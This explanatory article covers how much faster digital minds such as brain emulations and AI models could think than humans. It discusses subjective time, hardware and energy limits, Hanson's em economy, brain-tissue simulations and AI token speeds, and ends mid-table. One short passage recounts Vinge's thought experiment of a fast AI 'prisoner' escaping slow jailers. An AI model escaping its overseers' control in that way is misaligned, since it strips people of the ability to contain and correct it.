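# Speed Differences Between Digital Minds and Biological Humans

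## What does it mean for a digital mind to run faster than a human?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It might be an AI designed from scratch or a copy of a particular person's brain. Human brains all work at roughly the same speed, but a program's speed depends on its hardware, so a digital mind could in principle think a person's thoughts in a thousandth of the time. No one has yet made a working copy of a human brain, but computer scientists, economists and philosophers have been writing about very fast minds since at least the 1980s. Much of their discussion is about what would happen to the people who stay at biological speed.

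Suppose a clinic scans a contract lawyer's brain, and at seven one morning a computer starts running the copy, which has all her memories up to that moment, at 1,000 times human speed. While the lawyer spends ten minutes making coffee, the copy lives through a week. At nine she types a question about a clause in a lease, which takes her two minutes, or 33 hours for the copy. The copy spends an hour thinking and writing a reply, which reaches her less than four seconds after she pressed send. She reads it in five minutes, or three and a half days for the copy. Shortly before four in the afternoon, the copy has lived a full year. The lawyer goes to bed at eleven and sleeps for eight hours, or eleven months for the copy. When she gets up, she is one day older and the copy is 2.7 years older. If the copy has kept human habits, it has slept about a thousand times, for 29 seconds each time on the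 lawyer's clock.

To the copy, the world outside the computer would look almost motionless. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine an upload (a mind copied into software) that watches the world through a camera and sees the same thousandfold slowdown. The economist Robin Hanson described some less obvious effects in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Ordinary computers would seem slower to a fast upload, so it would get less use out of them. The Earth would feel bigger because messages would seem to take longer. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the globe, which would feel like more than a minute to the lawyer's copy. Interest rates would also seem tiny, because savings at 5 per cent a year would take a thousand years of the copy's own life to earn that 5 per cent.

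### Terms and units

Definitions of a digital mind vary. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) uses observable traits, such as stable goals and personality, the ability to learn, general intelligence and the ability to act in an open-ended environment. A system needs several of these but not all, and Shiller leaves open whether it experiences anything. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts by Caviola and Saad, defines digital minds more narrowly, as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The broader definition is more useful for most questions about speed, because a fast system could replace a lawyer, for example, even if it felt nothing.

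The lawyer's copy is an emulation, which Hanson shortens to "em". His 1994 article explains how someone might make one. Scientists first learn how each small unit of a brain, such as a synapse or a cluster of cells, changes state in response to its neighbours. They then take a particular brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run the model on a computer. The model should behave like the original person even if nobody understands how the brain works at any higher level, much as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding what the program does.

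An emulation has to reproduce the inner workings of the brain as well as its typical output. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates this with a model built from a person's diary, which by this standard is only a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make up something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the workings of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would find the actual memory trace or report that there was none.

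Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays on the subject in 2021, prefers the term "digital person". In his *Digital People FAQ*, he uses it for simulated humans and for digital descendants of humanity not copied from a brain, as long as they have moral value and human rights and are at least as capable as people today.

Comparing the speeds of digital minds and biological humans requires two measures of time, wall-clock time and subjective time. Wall-clock time is what ordinary clocks and calendars measure. The speed-up factor, k, is the number of years of thinking that a digital mind does in one calendar year, and it equals 1 for a biological human. Subjective time is wall-clock time multiplied by k. The table shows how much subjective time passes for three values of k.

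| Wall-clock time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| A night's sleep (8 hours) | 3.3 days | 11 months | about 910 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 83 years | 83,000 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

A digital mind's speed relative to a human's can change during its life, and it can also run slower than a human. In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulations ("ems"), a "kilo-em" runs at 1,000 times human speed and a "milli-em" at a thousandth of it, and an em changes speed by changing hardware. The maximum speed depends on that hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom think that thousands of times human speed is likely and that millions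 may be possible.

They also treat subjective time as the right measure of how much a mind gains from living longer. This is a moral claim that people were debating well before 2020. In *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) opened an online discussion of the question with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's passage about the slowed-down world. The conversions in the table hold whoever is right, because they measure only the amount of thinking, not welfare.

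### Speed, copies and better thinking

Discussions of superhuman minds often conflate thinking faster, having more minds at work, and thinking better. Speed and numbers are the easiest to confuse because either can produce the same total amount of thinking. If N minds each run at k times human speed, they do N × k years of thinking per calendar year. A thousand minds at human speed do 1,000 years of thinking, and so does one mind at 1,000 times human speed. The two might even cost the same, since Hanson expects the cost of running an em (a brain emulation) to rise roughly in proportion to its speed.

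The difference appears when some steps have to wait for others. Take a project that needs S years of thinking in strict sequence and another P years that the team can divide up freely. If the minds share the divisible part evenly and lose no time in talking to each other, the project takes this many calendar years:

(S + P/N) / k

Say S is 10 and P is 90. A thousand minds at human speed need slightly more than ten years, nearly all of it spent on the sequential part, where extra minds are no help. One mind at 1,000 times human speed has to do all hundred years of work alone and still finishes in about five weeks. A million more copies would not get the slow team below ten years. N has dropped out of the sequential part, so only a higher k shortens it. (The formula leaves out time spent waiting for the physical world, such as for a crop to grow, which faster thinking does not shorten either.)

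*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives a more everyday example. Someone looking for a fact on the internet would find it ten times sooner at ten times the speed, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide notes that members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but replies that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another. That reply seems to me too hasty for emulations, because a fast copy of one lawyer starts out with only that lawyer's knowledge and habits.

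Thinking faster is different from thinking better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind.

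Bostrom's book distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually lead to the others. For instance, a fast mind might use its extra time to design a smarter one.

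Nick Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence, which Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic holds up, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed equal about four and a half years, and eight hours at a million times equal a little over 900 years.

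Bostrom then imagines a human friend dropping a teacup in front of a mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a human one. The cup drifts towards the carpet for "several hours", long enough for the mind to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. He exaggerates somewhat. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be 75 minutes for the mind, still long enough to order a replacement. A three-hour fall would need a drop of nearly six metres.

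### Where the idea came from

An early version of the argument did without fast minds altogether. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the pace depended on how many computer scientists were at work. Once machines can do that work, cheaper computing buys more machine scientists, and they make computing cheaper still. He wrote this as two equations:

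dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, x is the computing power a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on machines, and A is a constant Solomonoff set to match the four-year halving. With c and x both starting at 1 and R at 0.1, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and claimed only that the research community would become at least 100 times as large as the human one. He compared the result to a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, arriving in a single year. Every machine in this model could think at human speed, because the growth comes from N.

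Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them. He thought the prisoner would find a way out within years of its own time. But he also believed that most speculation relied too heavily on minds that were only fast, and that strong superhumanity, which involves more than speed, was the better guide to the future.

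Hanson (1992), in *Lillipution Uploads*, wrote that an uploaded brain on a desktop computer might run many millions of times faster than ordinary people. Two years later he thought that very fast hardware might not earn back its cost until whole communities of uploads had settled on a higher speed, because the first uploads would work alongside humans and manage processes that engineers had tuned to human pace. He also argued that copying would change the world more than speed would. Later, in *The Age of Em*, he settled on 1,000 times human speed as typical.

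Bostrom's contribution in 2014 was mostly to organize these ideas by separating speed from the number of minds and their quality. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* added an account of why ordinary people might want to speed up. In one sketch, people go digital because a job offer requires them to work at the same speed as their digital colleagues. In the other, a temporary copy that has finished its task can retire to a community of slow-running minds, where it hardly notices the slowness because everyone around it is slow too.

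### Would the copy be a mind at all?

All of this assumes that carrying out the right computation is enough for a computer to reproduce the mind. Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that two widely respected critics, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, rejected the idea of machine minds. Penrose holds that human understanding does something no algorithm can do, and Searle holds that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program behaves.

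Karnofsky defends the assumption with a thought experiment. If someone replaced one neuron in his brain with an electronic device that gave the same outputs for the same inputs, he would act exactly as before. He still would if they replaced the rest one by one. He would never say that his experience was fading, because the thought experiment rules out any change in behaviour. At the end his brain would be a digital machine, and he concludes that a computer running the same processes would be conscious for the same reasons he is.

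The argument makes a good case that the person would never report a change, but it is less convincing that nothing changed, since someone who sides with Searle can say that the experience faded while the reports continued. It also assumes that a device could match a neuron exactly, which Penrose would deny. Karnofsky expects most philosophers who accept physicalism, the view that everything is physical, to agree with him, and he cites a survey in which 56.5 per cent of philosophers accepted it and 27.1 per cent did not. But he says that the step from physicalism to conscious simulations rests on his impression of the field.

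If Searle is right, the lawyer's copy might experience nothing during its 2.7 years, but it would still answer her question about the lease in four seconds, compete just as hard for her work, and insist that it is conscious, as Hanson and Karnofsky both expect an accurate copy to do. If Penrose is right, no ordinary computer could reproduce everything the lawyer's mind can do, at any speed.

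## How fast could a digital mind run, and what would speed cost?

The popular estimate compares clock rates. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs two or three billion cycles, so by this estimate a mind on a chip should run about ten million times as fast as a brain. A post on a transhumanist mailing list, *Upload/Download*, assumes a slower chip and puts the brain's equivalent clock rate at about 200 cycles per second. It concludes that moderately fast hardware could run a mind a million times faster.

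The division is correct, but a nerve impulse involves much more work than a processor cycle. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses before it fires, so a processor that does one small piece of arithmetic per cycle needs many cycles to work out whether a single neuron should fire.

*Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, estimates how much faster than a brain an emulation could run. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about ten billion times faster. If a program could compute one firing in 10,000 of those cycles, the emulation would run a million times faster than a brain. The 10,000 figure is Hanson's assumption. Ordinary circuits are also far slower than the fastest ones. On a processor with 2 billion cycles a second, 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, so the emulation would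 run 4,000 times faster than a brain.

He also compares how fast signals travel. Nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. This ratio limits how much faster than a brain hardware of the same size could run, and smaller hardware would raise the limit.

### What today's chips could manage

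Hanson's estimate assumes enough parallel circuits to simulate every neuron at the same time. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates the computing power needed on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, when millions of neurons have to share each chip. In its simplest form, the simulation updates each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. Running this at human speed takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 200,000 chips. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so in over 99.9 per cent of those updates no signal has arrived at the synapse. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and uses less precise numbers, the requirement falls to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second.

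Memory then becomes the problem, because the state of the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes and each chip holds only 80 gigabytes. The essay estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 chips, at a rental cost of $40,000 an hour. That chip count looks too low, since even 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds of computing per step. Each step can take 100 microseconds at human speed and 20 at five times human speed, but only 10 at ten times, which is too short. The author therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed. Using more chips would raise the limit because each would handle fewer neurons. With 50,000 chips, a step would take about 4.4 microseconds of computing, and ten times human speed looks possible. At 100 times human speed, the whole step would have to fit into one microsecond,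 which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and come back, and adding chips wouldn't shorten that delay.

The essay assumes that all the chips exchange messages at every step, which is more often than simulating a brain requires. Even the fastest nerve fibres need a millisecond to carry a signal 12 centimetres. A chip simulating one side of the brain could therefore wait ten steps between messages to the other side without delaying any signals, as long as neighbouring neurons shared a chip. That might raise the limit from 100 times human speed to nearer 1,000.

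The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing does. Chip makers are also improving these parts more slowly. Operations per chip grow about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth grows 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, ten years would bring about 240 times the operations per chip but only about five times the bandwidth between chips.

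So Hanson's million and the essay's five are estimates for different hardware. The essay describes general-purpose chips in a data centre, while Hanson describes what someone might build for the purpose with much better technology. Nothing in physics fixes how many neurons share a chip. But a million-fold mind would have to fit in a machine hardly bigger than a head, because the millisecond that a nerve signal has to cross the brain would shrink to a billionth of a second, in which a signal on a circuit board travels 15 centimetres. Heat would also have to be removed from that small space.

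### Hanson's price of speed

Hanson expects cost to rise in proportion to speed because the brain is so parallel. If each processor in an emulation handles a thousand neurons in turn, the owner can double the speed by buying twice as many processors and giving each of them 500 neurons. This doubles both the cost and the thinking done per day, so an hour of thought costs the same as before. The lawyer's copy at 1,000 times human speed costs 1,000 times as much per calendar hour as a copy at human speed, but the same per contract.

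This works until there are no more neurons to share out. After that, a faster mind needs faster circuits, which generally use more energy per operation. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed, and guesses that it is about a million times human speed, or lower if energy and cooling are expensive. Above that speed, he writes in his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, each further 1 per cent of speed adds more than 1 per cent to the cost, and this premium grows without limit as speed approaches some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed. Short bursts might be cheap if the hardware can absorb heat for a while.

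In the *Introduction* to the book, he extends the range in which cost is proportional to speed down to a million times slower than a human. The fastest ems in that range would run a trillion times as fast as the slowest and cost a trillion times as much.

The 2026 essay implies a different cost curve for current hardware. An emulation needs 20,000 chips to hold its memory whether it runs at human speed or five times faster, so the rent is $40,000 an hour either way. An hour of subjective thought therefore costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times that speed. Running faster adds nothing to the rent up to a point, but soon after that point the hardware can't run the emulation any faster, however much is spent. Hanson's straight line would apply only to hardware where computing, rather than memory, makes up most of the cost.

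Proportional cost also limits what very fast minds could do. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argues that a million brilliant researchers, each running at a million times human speed, would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed. Some people imagine such a team finishing centuries of AI research in a fraction of a second, but the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it.

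### Why a thousand times?

If an hour of thought costs the same at any speed from a millionth to a million times human speed, cost is no reason to prefer one speed over another in that range. Hanson bases his typical speed of about 1,000 times human on two other considerations, one that favors faster ems and one that limits their speed.

Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month and jobs to change as it grows, so ems' skills would go out of date. A century is 1,200 months, so an em would have to run at about 1,200 times human speed to use its training for a subjective century within one doubling. Slower ems would see their jobs change in mid-career. Signal delay is a reason not to run too fast. At 1,000 times human speed, two ems can talk across about 15 kilometres without noticing a lag, which is enough for a dense city. Faster ems would find parts of their own city too far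 away for a normal meeting.

The two limits meet near a speed-up of 1,000, and the chapter *Variations* gives a range of 250 to 4,000, a factor of four either way. I would make the range much wider, because the lower limit depends entirely on the growth forecast. Hanson says today's economy doubles about every fifteen years. At that rate, fitting a century-long career within one doubling needs a speed-up of only about seven. The signal-delay limit would still rule out speed-ups above 1,000, but it gives no reason to run that fast.

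He doesn't expect the typical speed to stay fixed either. Once most ems had moved up to the faster standard, the typical speed might slowly fall as cities spread out and signals took longer to cross them.

Some jobs would need other speeds. Hanson wrote *Fast Em Bosses* after criticizing the writer Keith Henson's assumption that sexual competition would drive ems to run as fast as physics allows. Hanson thinks the work matters more. An em that talks to humans all day would stay near human speed, while one that manages a machine should react about as fast as the machine can move. If two tasks depend closely on each other, a single fast em could do both without needing meetings to coordinate them. For the same reason, one very fast em might write all of a large program. Workers might also sleep and take holidays at high speed to return to work sooner. Since ems that often talk to each other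 need similar speeds, he expects speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times as fast as the one below.

Sixteen ems running at sixteen times human speed do as much thinking as 256 ems at human speed, but they need only a sixteenth of the memory because there are fewer minds to store. If computing costs the same either way, the smaller, faster team is cheaper. The savings depend on the price of memory, which also determines how slowly it makes sense to run a mind.

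### The slowest minds

An em needs roughly the same amount of memory at any speed, because its whole brain state has to be somewhere. Its cost per calendar hour is therefore

m + ck

where m is the rent on its memory, c is the cost of computing at human speed, and k is the speed-up factor. When k is large, the memory hardly matters, and halving the speed nearly halves the bill. When k falls to m/c, memory makes up half the bill, and halving the speed again saves only a quarter. Soon after that, slowing down saves almost nothing. Hanson therefore expects the slowest ems to run at about k = m/c.

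Hanson estimated the speed of the slowest ems by combining hardware prices with estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity collected by Grace's research group, AI Impacts. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports his range as one hundred-trillionth to one millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle speed, one subjective second takes 317 years, and an em running since the Big Bang would have experienced about 16 months. Grace gives an hour and a thousand years for the slow and fast ends of the range, but the second figure should be nearly 14,000 years.

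Hanson's range of a hundred million to one is a very weak estimate, and it assumes that memory and computing prices keep falling at similar rates. It is plausible for a very slow mind stored on cheap discs, with a single processor working through it piece by piece. The 2026 essay seems to contradict the range, since in its estimates memory already accounts for most of the cost at human speed, but those estimates are for the expensive, fast memory inside an AI chip.

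He expects many ems to retire to slow speeds when they can no longer compete for work, because running slowly costs so little. Grace remarks that immortality at the slowest speeds looks a lot like dying. If the em economy lasted a thousand years, an em running at the middle estimate of those speeds would experience it as three seconds.

### Conversations and bodies

The 15 kilometres come from a short calculation. Hanson takes it that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality when the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. Suppose they tolerate a delay of 0.05 subjective seconds. On an ordinary clock that is 0.05/k seconds, so light can cover a distance of

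c × 0.05 / k

where c is now the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres per second. At k = 1,000 the answer is 15 kilometres, or about 10 through optical fibre, which slows light by a third.

To keep up with a mind that runs k times faster than a human's, a body must be about 1/k of human height. If a robot's hand moves at the same speed as a human hand, it can finish a gesture in a thousandth of the time only if the gesture is a thousandth as long. Hanson reaches the same conclusion from resonance. A small limb swings or vibrates with a shorter natural period than a large one, and a brain controls a limb best when its reaction time roughly matches that period.

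The table applies both rules, starting from a person 1.8 metres tall. The speeds of 256 and 4,100 are close to the ends of Hanson's range for typical ems, and 16 million is well above his top cheap speed.

| Speed-up factor | Longest distance for easy conversation | Height of a matching body |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 59 km | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 1.8 mm |
| 4,100 | 3.7 km | 0.44 mm |
| 1 million | 15 m | 0.0018 mm |
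| 16 million | 94 cm | 0.0001 mm |

Hanson's own figures fit this. His 1994 article pairs a mind about 260 times as fast as a human with a 7-millimetre body. The book pairs a mind 1,000 times as fast with a 2-millimetre body, although its online summary rounds this to a millimetre.

An em running at 4,100 times human speed could chat with friends across a town centre, but at 16 million times they would have to be within arm's reach. People who accept longer pauses can spread out further. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* describes hypothetical uploads that live at a million times human speed and tolerate delays of up to a second, twenty times the delay in the table. Even so, each tenfold increase in speed cuts the largest possible community by a factor of a hundred, from 2.8 billion residents at 100,000 times human speed to about 28 million at a million times.

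If two ems run at different speeds, the slower one can also move to faster hardware for the length of the meeting. This does not help with distance unless the mind also travels.

Real animals follow the body rule only loosely. Save the Elephants' *Not so fast* describes a study of land mammals in which an elephant's reflexes took about 17 times as long as a shrew's, although an elephant's body is around a hundred times the length. Small animals also move their limbs more slowly than big ones. From bacteria to large vertebrates, top speed rises roughly in proportion to length. So Hanson's rule needs an engineered body, with motors and materials much better than a shrew's muscles. The reflex study does support his idea about matching. In running animals of every size, the response takes up nearly all the time available for the movement, so their brains are barely quick enough for their bodies.

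A tiny body would also feel strange to its owner. To an em at k = 1,000, gravity would seem 1,000 times weaker, but a breeze would feel like a gale. If the em tripped, it would take about 19 milliseconds to fall its own height, which would feel like 19 seconds to the em.

The em's brain might not fit inside such a small body. A human body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, so a body a million times smaller in each dimension would have about 7 billion, fewer than the 86 billion neurons the em has to simulate. The 2026 essay estimates that the brain's wiring holds about 1.7 × 10^16 bits of information. Even in the 2-millimetre body, a brain scaled down a thousand times in each dimension would have only about eight atoms for each bit. In 1994, Hanson suggested keeping the brain elsewhere and controlling the body remotely. The brain would have to be nearby, because signals between it and the body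 would face the same delays as a conversation.

### Heat

Even a body large enough to hold its brain would have trouble keeping cool. In 1994 Hanson calculated that the brain of his 7-millimetre upload would use about 16 watts, and joked that it would "glow like Tinkerbell" unless it lived underwater. That is a little less power than a human brain uses, but the heat would have to leave through about a quarter of a square centimetre of skin, at some 600 times the intensity of full sunlight. The heat through each square centimetre grows with the cube of the speed, because power rises in proportion to k while skin area falls with its square. At k = 1,000 and the same efficiency, it would be more than half the heat leaving the same area of the Sun's surface.

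Larger machines can be cooled with piped water. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* describes uploads that run a million times faster than a human brain and draw 20 kilowatts each. A litre of seawater per second carries away each upload's heat, warming by about 5°C. This works only because the hardware does a thousand times as much thinking per joule as a brain does. At the brain's efficiency, each upload would need 20 megawatts.

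Current chips are much less efficient than a brain. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips in the 2026 essay would use about 14 megawatts to run one mind at human speed. A brain uses 20 watts. The chips would need to become about 700,000 times more efficient to match the brain, and about 700 million times more efficient to match what the seawater scheme assumes.

An emulation that reproduces less detail would narrow the gap. The essay cites Joe Carlsmith's central estimate from 2020 that 10^15 operations a second are enough to do what a brain does, which is several hundred times fewer than the detailed simulation needs. But nobody knows how much detail an emulation could leave out and still be the same person.

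Ordinary computing requires a minimum amount of energy. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An emulation that does 10^18 operations a second at human speed, and erases one 16-bit number in each, would have to give off at least 0.05 watts. The minimum rises to about 50 watts at 1,000 times human speed and 50 kilowatts at a million times. Landauer's limit would therefore allow very fast minds, although the million-fold upload on 20 kilowatts could not run this emulation.

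The energy use of conventional chips will probably level off far above Landauer's limit. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) warns that these chips are fast approaching practical limits on energy efficiency. Industry plans projected that the energy needed to switch the smallest transistor would settle at about 2 electronvolts, roughly 110 times Landauer's limit. Real circuits use wider transistors, several to a gate, and lose more energy to stray capacitance, so a working gate uses several thousand times the limit.

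Reversible computing gets around the limit because Landauer's argument applies only to erasing information. As American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* explains, a reversible circuit has as many outputs as inputs, and the outputs are enough to work out the inputs. The circuit loses no information, so it gives off no heat from losing it. To clear an intermediate result it no longer needs, a reversible computer runs the calculation backwards instead of erasing the result. An ideal one would need no more energy once it was running, just as a car without friction would keep cruising once it was up to speed.

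Real circuits do have friction, and it gets worse with speed. In this kind of hardware, the energy lost per operation rises roughly in proportion to the rate f at which each circuit works. Running the circuits slowly saves energy, but the owner then has to rent more of them to get the same work done. The cost per operation is

h/f + ef

where h is the rent on a circuit and e reflects the price of energy and cooling. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which would explain why Hanson expects ems on reversible hardware to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling. It also means that the cheap way to speed up a mind is to add more circuits at the same slow rate, so cost can stay proportional to speed. The extra circuits take up room, however, and the fastest minds have very little room before their own signals arrive late.

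Hanson assumes that ems will have such hardware and that it will use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. Engineers have shown that the basic principles work in semiconductor and superconducting circuits. One remaining problem is the power supply, which has to recover nearly all the energy it delivers in each of billions of cycles, because the rest turns into heat.

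## How fast do brain simulations and AI models run today?

No one has emulated a human brain, so the evidence on speed comes from simulations of brain tissue and from AI models. The simulations copy how a brain works, but they cover only a tiny part of one and can't do human work. AI models do a great deal of human work by other means. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, modern AI architectures differ fundamentally from brain models, even though the two fields share much of their vocabulary. We can therefore infer little about the speed of one kind of system from the speed of the other.

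### Simulated brain tissue

Neuroscientists measure the speed of a simulation by its real-time factor:

real-time factor = seconds of computing / seconds of simulated activity

A real-time factor of 1 means that the simulation runs at biological speed. A factor of 10 means it runs ten times slower, and a factor of 0.1 means it runs ten times faster. For a complete emulation, the speed-up factor k would be 1 divided by the real-time factor.

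The usual test case is a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of a mammal's sensory cortex. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) gives its size as 77,169 neurons and around 300 million synapses, so it has about one neuron for every 1.1 million in a human brain. Each neuron follows a short equation:

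τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + RI

V is the neuron's voltage, E the voltage at rest, R the neuron's electrical resistance, I the current arriving from other neurons, and τ the time it takes for a disturbance to fade. Incoming signals push the voltage up, and it leaks back towards rest. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020) describes this as one of the simplest models of a firing neuron. The model treats the cell as a single point, without branches.

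The first machine to run this model in real time was neuromorphic, meaning its chips were designed for networks of firing neurons. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) describes tests that simulated ten seconds of activity in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. To keep up, the machine had to finish each of the 100,000 steps within 0.1 milliseconds.

Two years later, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran the full model on a single conventional compute node in less time than the activity would take in a brain ("sub-realtime" means a real-time factor below 1). A factor of 1 is enough for controlling a robot, but they wanted the extra speed for studying learning and development, which take hours or days in an animal.

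Simulation speed depends on software as well as hardware. *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023) compares three simulation programs on the same model. Its CPU runs were slower than those of Kurth and colleagues, probably because the two groups used different versions of the code. Speed also depends on how a simulation handles signals from the rest of the brain. Simulating them one by one takes a lot of computation, so some runs replace them with a steady current.

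Analogue hardware is much faster. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 chip contains small circuits whose voltages follow the equation above, so it doesn't have to calculate them. Because the circuits are tiny, their voltages rise and leak about 1,000 times faster than a neuron's. Hanson considers that speed typical for an em, but a BrainScaleS-2 chip has only 512 neurons and about 130,000 synapses. Matching the number of synapses in the square millimetre of cortex would take about 2,300 chips, and the signals between them would also have to travel a thousand times faster than in a brain.

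The largest detailed brain simulation so far runs slower than a real brain. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team announced a model of the whole mouse cortex that runs on the supercomputer Fugaku, which has 158,976 nodes according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that the model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov, a team member, told GeekWire that each neuron is a branching tree of several hundred interacting compartments. One second of activity took up to 32 seconds to compute, so a simulated day could take about a month.

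Most of that time goes to computing detail. Fugaku can do more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10^19 in 32 seconds, though the simulation will have used only part of that capacity. The 2026 essay on whole brain emulation estimated almost the same number of operations for one second of an entire human brain, which has over 9,000 times as many neurons as the simulation, because it assumed a much simpler model. *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* lists several things that even the more detailed model omits, including detailed input from the senses, the chemicals that adjust whole regions at once, and plasticity, the changes in connections that a mind needs to learn and form lasting memories, however fast it runs.

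A simulation can also have as many neurons as a human brain without being close to an emulation. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs Fugaku, exhibited a simulation with about 86 billion neurons. But nobody has mapped the synapses of a human brain, so no simulation of that size can have a real person's wiring.

In October 2024 a consortium published a map of all the connections in a fruit fly's brain. The brain has more than 140,000 neurons, about twice as many as the square millimetre of cortex, so a simple model of it should not be difficult to run in real time. Researchers have simulated fly brains from this map, but Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* proposes a stricter test for the much smaller nervous system of a worm. The simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as a real one would, and its errors should not build up over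 time. A wiring diagram isn't enough for that, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds.

This is why the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* names data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No one has recorded the whole brain of any animal at the level of single neurons. The report's minimum for an emulation includes nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses and the different cell types. Both cortex models fall short of this minimum, the square millimetre because its builders drew the connections at random from measured probabilities, and the mouse model because it covers only the cortex. The report considers faithful emulations plausible within the decade for animals with fewer than a million neurons, and estimates that they would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human brain simulation is likely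 a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, although AI that speeds up neuroscience could shorten the wait.

### Words per second

AI models write in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In August 2026, the chip maker Cerebras and OpenAI introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. Er (2026) wrote in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that this is 11 times the output speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. These ratios imply about 68 tokens a second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8.

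Larger models can run even faster on the same type of hardware. Kimi K3, a model with 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), runs at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second, according to SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Cerebras post. In October 2026 the cloud company Gimlet set a goal of 3,000 tokens a second with Cerebras chips, according to Lagonsin's *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (2026).

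People speak at around 150 words a minute (2.5 a second) and read silently at around 240 (four a second). The table compares these rates with those of the models.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per second | Compared with speech | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
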